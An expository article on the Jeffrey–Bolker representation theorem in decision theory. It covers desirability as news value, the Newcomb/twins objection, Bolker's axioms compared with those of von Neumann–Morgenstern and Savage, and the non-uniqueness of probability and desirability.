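# The Jeffrey–Bolker representation theorem and preferences over propositions

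## Propositions as the objects of both belief and desire

The Jeffrey–Bolker representation theorem belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together. It concerns an agent who ranks propositions (things that can be true or false, such as "it rains" or "I take the left path") by how much she would welcome their being true. If her ranking meets certain conditions, there are probabilities representing her beliefs and desirabilities representing her desires that together reproduce it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker provided the axioms and proof in papers published in 1966 and 1967.

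Both men worked with expected value, which is the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket that pays $8 with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $2. Orthodox decision theory extends this from money to whatever the agent cares about. According to the theory, she should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, calculated from her own values and probabilities. These probabilities measure how confident she is, from 0 for no confidence to 1 for certainty.

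Nobody can observe such numbers directly, so their use is usually justified by a representation theorem, under which any preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be described by numbers of a stated kind. The simplest example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, takes a finite list of options. Suppose the agent can compare any two of them, and her preferences are transitive: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Then the options can be numbered so that a preferred option always has a higher number. These numbers show only the order of the options (1, 2, 300 would do as well as 1, 2, 3), so it makes no sense to average them. Expected values require richer preferences and stronger axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind for lotteries with stated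 odds, and Leonard Savage proved one in which the odds are derived from the preferences.

Such theorems show only that the agent's preferences are as they would be if she calculated expected utilities, not that she actually does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a person who is confused about bets on a coin. She may bet as if the probability of heads were 60%, even though past tosses have led her to believe it is 40%.

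### One algebra for acts, states and outcomes

Savage distinguished states of the world, outcomes and acts. An agent assigns probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes, and her acts determine which outcome she gets in each state. Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, each with both a probability and a desirability. For example, the agent assigns both to the propositions that it rains, that she carries an umbrella and that she arrives dry. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and it is not otherwise distinguished from other propositions in the formal theory.

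We can think of a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. "It rains" is the set of worlds in which it rains. "A or B" is the set of worlds in A, B or both, "A and B" is the set of worlds in both, and "not A" is the set of worlds outside A. A collection of propositions is a Boolean algebra if applying "and", "or" and "not" to its members always produces a member of the collection. The smallest one that contains "it rains" has four members: that proposition, its negation, the certain proposition ("it rains or it does not", true in every world) and the impossible one ("it rains and it does not", true in none). Jeffrey's agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one.

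Most of the propositions an agent ranks are not up to her, so what it means to prefer one to another needs explaining. According to Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, an agent prefers A to B if, all things considered, she would rather learn that A is true than learn that B is. She can therefore prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she has no influence on the weather, an example Jeffrey gives in a later chapter, *Decision*. Her own acts belong to the same ranking, and she compares them as news about herself.

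Some philosophers object to assigning probabilities to an agent's own acts. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent has no degree of belief about what she will do while she is making up her mind. This would be a problem for Jeffrey, who evaluates an act by probabilities conditional on it and so needs the act to have a probability. Joyce replied that a deliberator may reasonably have such probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, he grants that bets measure them poorly, because a bet on one's own future act may change the chance of performing it.

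### The desirability formula

One equation ties belief and desire together. For any A and B that cannot both be true,

Des(A or B) = [P(A)Des(A) + P(B)Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

where P is probability and Des desirability. The desirability of "A or B" is thus an average of the two desirabilities, and the more probable of the two counts for more. Put another way, it is the value the agent expects on the supposition that "A or B" is true.

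Savage had offered "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome, something with a value of its own that does not depend on the odds of anything else. The philosopher John Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, pointed out that it is nothing of the kind. The swimmer might get cramp, and how much she welcomes the swim depends on how likely she thinks that is. Suppose she gives "I swim and get cramp" a probability of 0.05 and a desirability of −10, and "I swim without cramp" a probability of 0.45 and a desirability of +6. Then the desirability of the swim is

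(0.05 × −10 + 0.45 × 6) / (0.05 + 0.45) = 2.2 / 0.5 = 4.4.

The −10 is itself an average over the cases in which the cramp drowns her and those in which it does not. Broome points out that this division into cases can continue indefinitely. In Bolker's version of the theory, every proposition divides further, so every desirability depends on judgments of probability.

The swim can also be divided by water temperature instead of by cramp. If cramp strikes only in cold water, the cold swims consist of the crampy ones (probability 0.05, desirability −10) and some harmless ones (say 0.15 and +4), while the warm swims have probability 0.30 and desirability +7. These figures agree with the earlier ones, because the harmless cold swims and the warm swims average out at +6. A cold swim now has a desirability of (−0.5 + 0.6) / 0.20 = 0.5, and averaging cold with warm gives (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 7)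 / 0.50 = 4.4, as before. The result is the same because probability times desirability adds up over incompatible propositions, and a sum does not depend on how its terms are grouped.

Joyce calls this property partition invariance (a partition is a division into cases exactly one of which is true), and he thinks any acceptable theory of choice must have it. Savage's formula lacks it. His formula is sure to give the right answer only in what Joyce, following Savage, calls "grand world" decisions, where the description of each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. Nobody deciding whether to swim has such descriptions. People divide a problem into a few rough cases, each of which leaves a good deal open. If the value of an act depended on which rough cases they picked, two correct descriptions of one problem could support opposite choices, and the fact that an act had the highest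 expected value would be no reason to choose it.

The formula also shows that some natural assumptions about preference are mistaken. For example, a person can prefer A to B without preferring B's falsity to A's. Jeffrey illustrates this in *Decision* with "death before dishonour". A is the proposition that you are dead tomorrow, B is the proposition that you are dishonoured today, and you intend to die if dishonoured. He gives three of the four combinations a probability of 0.33: death with dishonour (desirability 0), death without it (1), and neither (10). The fourth, living on in dishonour, has a probability of 0.01 and a desirability of −100. Death then has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, so you prefer A to B. But "I am not dead tomorrow" has a desirability of 6.8 and "I am not dishonoured today" only 5.5, so you also prefer A's falsity to B's. This is because learning that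 you survive makes the best case almost certain, whereas learning that you keep your honour still leaves an even chance of death.

By a convenient convention, Broome gives the certain proposition a desirability of 0. The swimmer already knows that she will either swim or not swim, so this is no news to her. Good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. Since she thinks it 0.5 probable that she will swim, and swimming has a desirability of 4.4, not swimming must have a desirability of −4.4 for the two to average to 0. The convention makes desirability relative to what the agent now expects. Once she is sure she will swim, "I swim" is no longer news, and its desirability is 0 if the scale is reset in the same way, however much she is looking forward to the swim.

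### Acts as news, and the causal objection

In the first edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey advised agents to perform whichever available act has the greatest desirability. This advice runs into trouble when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Broome illustrates the problem with a case from David Lewis. You and your twin cannot communicate, and each of you must act nice or nasty. You care only about your own payoff, which is the first number in each cell.

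| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You act nice | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| You act nasty | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two of you think very much alike, and you know it. Suppose that, whichever way you act, there is a 0.9 probability that she does the same. The payoffs can serve as desirabilities; their zero point differs from Broome's, but this doesn't affect the ranking. Acting nice scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. By Jeffrey's rule you should act nice, as you should whenever the probability of matching is above 7/11, or about 64%.

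Your choice doesn't affect your twin's. Acting nasty gets you 7 instead of 5 if she acts nice, and 1 instead of 0 if she acts nasty. Most people conclude that a self-interested player should act nasty, and that Jeffrey's rule confuses evidence with causation, since acting nice is evidence that your twin will too but doesn't cause her to.

Broome thinks such situations are common. A worker who cares only about her own interest does better by staying out of the union, since she gets the benefits without paying the dues. But she resembles her fellow workers, so her joining would be a sign that many of them will join. Similarly, a government deciding whether to expand the money supply faces a public that has probably foreseen its decision. Expansion is then a sign of inflation, and restraint a sign of stable prices. Yet many economists hold that, once the public's expectations are fixed, expansion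 does better whatever they are. This decision has the same form as Newcomb's problem, the thought experiment that started the debate. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take a second box with a thousand dollars in plain view.

Causal decision theory grew out of these cases. Its defenders replace the probability of a state given the act with some measure of what the act would bring about. If your twin's probability of acting nice is q whatever you do, then acting nice is worth 5q to you and acting nasty is worth 7q + (1 − q), which is always larger. Some philosophers accept Jeffrey's original verdict, though Jeffrey himself did not when he revised his book. They would take one box in Newcomb's problem, mainly because people who do so end up richer. Causal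 theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality.

### Three ways of answering it

The second edition (1983) contains a section on what Jeffrey called ratifiability. A decision is ratifiable if the act still looks best by the probabilities you expect to have once you have decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made this precise. You suppose that you will perform A, update your probabilities for the states accordingly, hold them fixed, and check whether any other act would do better. In the twins case, if you have settled on nice, you are 90% sure that your twin is nice. Nice is then worth 4.5, but switching to nasty would be worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, so nice is not ratifiable. If you have settled on nasty, it is worth 1.6 and switching would bring only 0.5, so nasty is ratifiable, as Jeffrey wanted.

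Skyrms identifies two weaknesses in the repair. First, sometimes no act passes the test. He imagines a "mean demon" who infallibly predicts your choice and arranges matters so that you lose 50 if you choose the first act and 100 if you choose the second, though in either case you would have lost nothing by choosing the other. Whichever you choose, you would rather have switched. Second, applying the test requires first identifying the states outside the agent's influence, which takes the kind of causal judgment that Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Anyone who has already identified those states can find the right act more simply by using Savage's formula.

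Jeffrey came to think that ratifiability failed in certain cases. In *Decision* he instead denied that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all, because they specify too much information. If your twin matches you 90% of the time and you match her 90% of the time, the probability of your acting nice must be exactly one half. But deliberation moves that probability towards 0 or 1, so some of the stated figures have to change. Jeffrey suggests that when an agent regards an act as a cause, the probabilities conditional on the act stay constant while she makes up her mind. In the twins' case, the probability of each act given their shared character stays constant instead. You are then finding out what sort of person you are, and have no real choice for the theory to get wrong. This protects the rule by excluding many of the cases it was meant to cover. It is also hard to accept, since the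 union member certainly seems to have a choice, and Joyce has argued that an agent can regard her decision as the cause of her act despite such correlations.

Broome gives up less, granting that the objections may be sound against the theory as an account of decision but denying that they undermine it as an account of value. He says that you ought to act nasty, but that it would be better for you if you acted nice. If you somehow learned that you were going to act nice, you would have good reason to be pleased, because your twin would probably be doing the same. Causal decision theory cannot express that sense of "better", which has some use, for instance to a government working out how good or bad various prospects would be for its citizens before it decides anything. Broome accepts that valuation must connect with decision in the end, but he does not say how.

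Joyce's answer is the most favourable to Jeffrey of the three, although he is a causal theorist. Causal decision theory as usually formulated is not partition invariant, so its recommendation can change with the way the states are divided. This happens in the twins case with Savage's formula, which weights each state by its unconditional probability. If the states are "my twin acts nice" and "my twin acts nasty", the formula favours acting nasty. If they are "my twin does the same as I do", with probability 0.9, and "my twin does the opposite", with probability 0.1, it gives 4.5 for nice and 1.6 for nasty. A causal theorist will object that the second pair are not proper states, since which of them is true depends on what you do. Some causal theorists therefore restrict the theory to approved partitions. Joyce wants a formula that works on all partitions, and argues that the only way to get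 one is to use Jeffrey's equation with different probabilities.

Those probabilities come from a procedure Lewis named imaging. To suppose that you act nasty, you move the probability of each world in which you act nice to the nearest world in which you act nasty. This leaves unchanged whatever your act does not influence, including your twin's behaviour, so if the probability that she acts nice was 0.5, it is still 0.5 under the supposition. Jeffrey's averaging then gives nasty a desirability of 4 and nice 2.5. If you instead suppose the act in the ordinary way, by conditioning on it as evidence, the same averaging gives 1.6 and 4.5 again. The two camps disagree about which kind of supposition should guide choice. Joyce, who writes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective", holds that this is their only disagreement.

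## Bolker's axioms compared with those of von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage

Jeffrey's formula takes an agent's probabilities and desirabilities as given, whereas Bolker's theorem derives both from her preferences. In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), Jeffrey wrote that the theorem came before his book and made it possible. Bolker had been thinking about quantum mechanics, where the expected value of a measured quantity obeys a similar averaging rule. *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker 1966) presented the result as mathematics, and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) applied it to Jeffrey's theory.

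### The setting and the four conditions

The agent's propositions form a Boolean algebra that is atomless, meaning that every possible proposition in it splits into more specific possible ones. No proposition in the algebra therefore describes a single complete world, because such a description could not be split further. The algebra is also complete, meaning that if it contains a collection of mutually incompatible propositions, even an infinite one, it also contains the proposition that one of them is true. The agent does not rank the impossible proposition, because its desirability would be 0 divided by 0. Her preferences must meet four conditions.

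1. Ordering: she can compare any two propositions, and her preferences are transitive.
2. Continuity: if a series of ever weaker (or ever more specific) propositions approaches A, and A ranks strictly between B and C, then from some point on every proposition in the series ranks strictly between B and C. For example, "more than 1 mm of rain falls", "more than 0.1 mm falls", "more than 0.01 mm falls" and so on approach "some rain falls".
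3. Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
4. Impartiality: suppose A and B are incompatible and she is indifferent between them. Suppose also that, for some C which is incompatible with both and which she ranks higher or lower than them, she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Then she is indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D incompatible with both.

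Averaging is easy to accept if we think of propositions as news. In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) imagine Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal and hopes that Alice rather than Bob will handle it. The news that one of the two will handle it should please her less than the news that Alice will, and more than the news that Bob will.

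### The test that impartiality protects

Impartiality is harder to motivate. Its purpose is to let us infer from an agent's preferences whether she thinks two propositions equally probable. Suppose A and B both have a desirability of 0, while C has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 1. If A has a probability of 0.2, then "A or C" has a desirability of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If B has a probability of 0.4, then "B or C" has a desirability of only about 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, because C has less weight in the average. The agent therefore prefers "A or C", from which we could infer that she thinks B more probable than A. If she thought A and B equally probable, she would be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C".

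This inference works only if the answer doesn't depend on the choice of C, which Jeffrey's formula guarantees. For example, if we replace C with a D that has a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 3, the scores are 1 and 0.6, and B again comes out as more probable. But Bolker can't appeal to the formula, since he is trying to derive it. He instead assumes that if A and B come out equally probable when tested with one third proposition, they will do so with any other.

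Jeffrey admitted this, writing that "The axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Broome explains that this is unsatisfactory because the test works only if the desirability of "A or C" is a probability-weighted average. Anyone who finds the axiom plausible for this reason has already accepted the theory it is supposed to support.

The encyclopedia entry offers a defence. Suppose you are indifferent between A and B, like C better than either, and are indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Then you must think A and B equally probable, since otherwise you would prefer the disjunction that gives the better chance of C. The same reasoning applies to any other third proposition. This defence assumes less than the full formula, since you need only prefer a better chance of something good. It still assumes that you have degrees of belief and that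 they guide your preferences in this way, so it doesn't fully answer Broome.

### Why the theorem holds

Bolker's existence theorem can now be stated. If an agent's preferences on a complete, atomless algebra meet all four conditions, there are a probability μ and a signed measure ν such that she likes A at least as much as B exactly when

ν(A)/μ(A) ≥ ν(B)/μ(B).

A signed measure is a quantity that adds up over incompatible propositions and may be negative. Here ν(A) is the probability of A times its desirability, so dividing it by μ(A) gives the desirability. Jeffrey's formula follows because μ and ν both add up. The swim in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 4.4, has a ν of 2.2.

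The proof is difficult, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* there seems to be no student-friendly introduction to it. Bolker outlined the main idea in a 1998 talk on *The Logic of Decision*, which he later published as *An Existence Theorem for the Logic of Decision* (2000). Choose a level of desirability x, and for each proposition A calculate

J(x, A) = x·μ(A) − ν(A).

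J is negative if A is better than x, zero if A is as good as x, and positive if A is worse. For the swim, it is −0.2 at x = 4, zero at x = 4.4 and 0.3 at x = 5. J is a signed measure for any fixed x, since its values add up over incompatible propositions, and it increases with x for any fixed A.

Bolker proved that any ranking which satisfies averaging comes from some family of signed measures J, one for each level x, that increase with x. The desirability of A is the level at which J(x, A) is zero. The converse, that such a family always produces averaging, is easy to check. If A is better than B, then at A's level J is zero for A and positive for B. J is therefore positive for "A or B", which must be worse than A. A similar calculation at B's level shows that "A or B" is better than B.

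Averaging alone does not guarantee that J has the simple form x·μ(A) − ν(A). For example, an agent's J might be 0.2x for A, 0.1x + 0.1x³ for B, 0.2x − 0.4 for C and 0.2x − 0.2 for D. Then A and B both have a desirability of 0, C has 2 and D has 1. "A or C" and "B or C" both have a desirability of 1, so A and B are equally probable by the test. But "A or D" has a desirability of 0.5 and "B or D" about 0.6, so B is less probable than A when the test uses D. This agent's preferences satisfy averaging, but the weight she gives B depends on what she combines it with, so no single number can serve as its probability. Impartiality rules out such preferences. Bolker showed that impartiality is equivalent to the existence of a μ and a ν that give J the simple form, once the levels are suitably numbered.

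Bolker compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate. Dropping that postulate allows other consistent geometries, and Bolker asked how much decision theory would remain under assumptions weaker than impartiality. He also called the axiom a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theories both use such gambles explicitly.

### Lotteries and independence

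The three theories differ mainly in what they ask the agent to rank.

| | von Neumann–Morgenstern | Savage | Bolker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects of preference | Lotteries over outcomes | Every function from states to outcomes | Every possible proposition in the algebra |
| Source of probabilities | Stated in each lottery | The agent's preferences | The agent's preferences |
| Axiom about combinations | Independence | Sure-thing principle | Averaging |
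| Axiom behind the probability test | None needed | P4 | Impartiality |
| Source of fine divisions | Lotteries at any odds | P6: arbitrarily improbable events | Atomless algebra |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern use lotteries to measure how much an agent prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with probability 3/4 and to Amsterdam otherwise, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The method requires her to rank lotteries at any odds, and her preferences must satisfy ordering, independence and a form of continuity. Under independence, if she likes Y at least as much as X, then replacing X with Y in any lottery between X and Z, without changing the odds,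 gives a lottery she likes at least as much.

Independence implies that a lottery between two prizes ranks between the prizes, which resembles averaging. But it also requires that mixing each of the two prizes with any third prize, at the same odds, preserve their ranking, whatever those odds are. In Bolker's theory, the odds in "I go to Cardiff or Amsterdam" are those the traveller already believes, and nobody can reset them to 3/4. Averaging requires only that the disjunction rank between its two parts, which is why Broome calls it much weaker than independence.

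A well-known problem of Maurice Allais's shows the difference. One of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. You can take $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on tickets 35–100. Many people take the certain $2,400. Now suppose that tickets 35–100 pay nothing under either option, so that the choice is between $2,400 on tickets 1–34 and $2,500 on tickets 2–34. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 option. This pair of choices violates independence, because the two options in each choice pay the same on tickets 35–100, so those tickets should make no difference.

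Averaging does not exclude these preferences. In Jeffrey's theory, "I get nothing, having turned down a certain $2,400" and "I get nothing, having taken one long shot over another" are different propositions, and an agent may find the first much worse. A defender of independence can also distinguish these outcomes by describing them in more detail. The preferences then no longer violate the axiom, but more detailed outcomes cause other problems in Savage's theory, as we'll see.

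Broome also objects that a gamble requires the agent to imagine causal relations other than those she believes in. For example, she may have to rank a gamble that gives fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin can determine the weather. When she considers "A or B", by contrast, she keeps her beliefs about how the world works. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

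### Savage's acts

Savage derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences about which event a prize should depend on. An agent who would rather receive the prize if it rains than if it snows thinks rain more probable. Savage's postulate P4 ensures that this preference is the same whatever the prize, so it plays the same role in his theory as the impartiality axiom does in Bolker's. Broome objects to P4 and impartiality on the same grounds.

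Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever E is false, the agent's preference between them should not depend on what that outcome is. This is reasonable only if the acts do not affect the probability of E. The Stanford entry considers a smoker deciding whether to quit. Her lifespan matters to her, but it can't serve as a state, because quitting would make a long life more probable. Savage's theory needs states such as her body's propensity to respond to smoking. Choosing those states requires knowing which things she thinks are independent of her acts, but the theory was supposed to discover her beliefs. Jeffrey's formula uses probabilities conditional on the act, so she can describe the problem as she sees it.

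The most common objection to Savage's theorem is that it requires the agent to rank contradictory acts. Savage treats an act as a function from states to outcomes, and his theorem needs the agent to rank every such function, which Broome named the rectangular field assumption. Another of Savage's postulates requires an outcome to be equally good in every state, so outcomes have to include whatever affects their value. Suppose you are choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend, and lemonade is better on a hot day. "I drink lemonade" is then too vague to be an outcome, and we need "I drink lemonade in hot weather" instead. But some acts assign that outcome to the cold-weather state. With two drinks and two kinds of weather, there are four outcomes and sixteen acts, and only four of those acts are consistent. With two drinks and ten kinds of weather, the proportion of consistent acts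 falls to one in ten billion.

Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, raise the problem for constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Someone goes to the airport and finds her flight cancelled. "I arrived by plane at such a time" is a possible outcome if the flight leaves, but Savage needs an act with that outcome, or one just as good, even in the state where the flight doesn't leave. Joyce is among those who consider nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result.

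The economist Robert Aumann put a similar objection to Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971. Savage replied that these acts, like construction lines in geometry, help with the measurement, and nobody has to be able to perform them. According to the Stanford entry, Dreier also argued, in *Rational preference* (1996), that the oddity of such acts matters less than critics think. This argument has some merit, since we can often say which of two impossible things we'd prefer. It is less convincing when the description contradicts itself, as with hot weather on a cold day, because it is unclear what we should imagine.

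Savage also meant his theory only for a "small world", a deliberately limited model of a decision. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory more widely. A small model contains fewer odd acts, though the lemonade example shows that it can still contain some. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and treats a small world as something that the analyst constructs. On this view, an expected-utility calculation is an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. The analogy may be good or bad, but the fact that a gamble is imaginary doesn't count against it.

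Savage's theory can also work with fewer odd acts. Gaifman and Liu proved that two constant acts are enough if the agent is not indifferent between them and we consider only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. They argue that realistic decisions never involve infinitely many outcomes.

### What Jeffrey and Bolker require in return

Bolker's agent has to rank a great many propositions, though not contradictions. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post that favours Jeffrey's framework over Savage's, objects that a preference ordering over such a structured set of objects is a lot to ask of an agent. The usual defence of atomlessness is that any proposition can be divided according to how some coin would land if tossed. Savage's P6 has the same defence, so neither theory has the advantage here. But an atomless algebra requires infinitely many such divisions,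 and completeness adds infinite disjunctions that no agent could write out. Gaifman and Liu object to Savage's similar assumption that events are closed under countably infinite combinations, and show that his theory can do without it. Their worry about how much an agent can realistically conceive also applies to Bolker's algebra.

All three theories assume that the agent can compare any two options, but this is more demanding when the options are propositions about anything. The Stanford entry asks whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Jeffrey allowed an agent's preferences to have gaps as long as she could fill them without violating the other conditions. This is a more reasonable standard, but the theorem then applies to her completed preferences, and she may be able to complete them in several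 ways.

Bolker's theory also cannot include possible propositions with a probability of 0. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and B has a probability of 0. By Jeffrey's formula, "A or B" is then exactly as desirable as A, but averaging requires it to be worse. Bolker therefore left such propositions out of the algebra. Broome accepts this for a single person, but when several people's preferences are defined over one algebra, it requires assuming that they all assign a probability of 0 to the same propositions. Another commenter on the forum post points out that probability 0 need not mean impossibility, since a physical constant has some exact value even if each exact value had a probability of 0. Bolker's agent can rank propositions about ranges of values, but not about exact ones.

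On the other hand, Bolker's probabilities have the advantage of being countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Samet and Schmeidler note that this follows from his continuity condition. Savage thought that rationality should not require countable additivity, and his axioms do not. Suppose there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. P6 then implies that each state has a probability of 0, although together they have a probability of 1. An act worth 1/n in state n is better in every state than an act worth nothing, yet both have an expected utility of 0. Expected utility is usually defended on the grounds that it protects agents from choosing options that are worse whatever happens, and the forum post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*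 presents ties of this kind as a weakness in that defence.

Samet and Schmeidler also show that a Jeffrey-style ranking does not need all of Bolker's assumptions. They fix one act in Savage's model, so that each state determines an outcome, and let the agent rank sets of states as news. Further detail then makes an outcome no better or worse. For example, if Eve cares only about whether the journal accepts her paper, "accepted" and "accepted, with Alice as editor" are equally good. They don't assume continuity, and they identify events of probability 0 from the agent's preferences instead of removing them beforehand. But they reintroduce a finite list of outcomes whose value doesn't depend on anything further. Broome had argued that even the value of a refreshing swim with friends depends on more than that description.

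## Why preferences do not fix a single probability and desirability

Bolker's existence theorem guarantees at least one pair of a probability and a desirability that fits an agent's preferences, and usually there are infinitely many. As in other theories of utility, we can add a constant to all the desirabilities or multiply them all by a positive number, because, like temperatures, they have no natural zero or unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows only these changes, and so does Savage's, whose axioms fix the probabilities completely. In Bolker's theory the probabilities can change too, as long as the desirabilities change with them.

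### The uniqueness theorem

Suppose μ is a probability and ν a signed measure (probability times desirability) that fit the preferences of an agent who is not indifferent between all propositions. Bolker proved that another pair μ′ and ν′ fits the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

ν′ = aν + bμ

μ′ = cν + dμ

where ad − bc > 0, μ′ is positive for every proposition she ranks, and μ′ of the certain proposition is 1. If we write U for desirability, then

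U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d).

This is a fractional linear transformation. According to Samet and Schmeidler, it was Kurt Gödel who suggested the underlying linear structure to Jeffrey.

One half of the theorem is easy to check. The new measures add up over incompatible propositions because the old ones do, so Jeffrey's formula still holds. The ranking also survives, since

U′(A) − U′(B) = (ad − bc)(U(A) − U(B)) / [(cU(A) + d)(cU(B) + d)],

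and everything on the right apart from U(A) − U(B) is positive. The hard half is that no other pairs fit.

The equations become simpler if the certain proposition has a desirability of 0 both before and after the change. Then b = 0 and d = 1, so

μ′ = μ(1 + cU) and U′ = aU/(1 + cU), with a > 0.

Here a changes only the unit of desirability, while c also changes the probabilities, which is not possible in other theories. If c is positive, good news becomes more probable and bad news less so, and the desirabilities change so that the preferences stay the same. If c is negative, the reverse happens.

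### Two paths and two worlds

In a 2018 example by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, a traveller can take a left or right path but does not know whether she is in L-world or R-world. In L-world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She gives each of the four combinations of path and world a probability of 0.25. The table shows her original numbers and those we get with a = 1 and c = −0.5.

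| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, L-world (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right path, L-world (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right path, R-world (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Left path, R-world (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |

Originally, going left has a desirability of (0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.25, and going right has −0.25. With the new numbers, going left has (0.125 × 2 − 0.3125 × 0.4)/0.4375 ≈ 0.29, and going right has about −0.22. She prefers the left path in both cases, and every other comparison is also unchanged.

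Her beliefs, however, are very different. At first, her choice of path was no evidence about which world she was in. Now going left is evidence for R-world, whose probability given that she goes left is 0.3125/0.4375 = 0.71 instead of 0.5. Going right is similarly evidence for L-world. Going left therefore makes it more likely that the left path leads to a swamp, but the city is now worth enough to make up for this.

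Since Bolker's algebra is atomless, each row stands for a region that divides further, and we have to assume that all parts of a region are equally desirable. Otherwise the change might not be allowed. If part of the city region had a desirability of 3, for example, c = −0.5 would give that part a negative probability. With equally desirable parts, c can be anything between −1 and 1. We can therefore infer from the traveller's preferences that her probability of going left is between 0.375 and 0.625 and her probability of reaching the city is between 0 and 0.5.

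### Probabilities and desirabilities as vectors

There is a geometrical way to see why this works, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, Scott Garrabrant developed, and Demski wrote up. We draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times desirability as the vertical one. The city's arrow is (0.25, 0.25) and the swamp's is (0.25, −0.125). If A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. Going left means reaching the city or the swamp, so its arrow is (0.5, 0.125).

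The slope of an arrow is the proposition's desirability, so the agent prefers whichever arrow points further anticlockwise. We can stretch, slant or turn the picture without changing this order, as long as we don't flip it over. The condition ad − bc > 0 rules out flipping. In the example, each arrow keeps its height and its tip slides sideways. The city moves to (0.125, 0.25), and the bandits move from (0.25, −0.25) to (0.375, −0.25). We could also turn the picture anticlockwise by about 27 degrees, then rescale it so that the certain proposition again has a probability of 1 and a desirability of 0. This gives the same new probabilities, and the same desirabilities apart from their unit. Demski calls such a change a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

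After we turn the picture, all the arrows must still point to the right, because probabilities are positive. The city's arrow starts at 45 degrees, so we can only turn the picture by less than 45 degrees. This is the same limit as c > −1.

### What stays fixed

Suppose now that desirability has no upper or lower bound. Some arrows then point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so even the slightest turn takes some of them past the vertical. Equivalently, 1 + cU is negative for some proposition unless c = 0. The probabilities are therefore unique, and only the zero and unit of desirability can change. In his 1998 talk on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker called this "classic uniqueness", and the usual situation "weird" uniqueness.

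Preferences fix a single probability only if desirability is unbounded in both directions. If it is unbounded only above, we can choose a small positive c so that U/(1 + cU) represents the same preferences but never exceeds 1/c. Broome points out that we can also turn a bounded scale with no best proposition into one that is unbounded above. An unbounded scale therefore needn't mean that the agent wants anything very badly.

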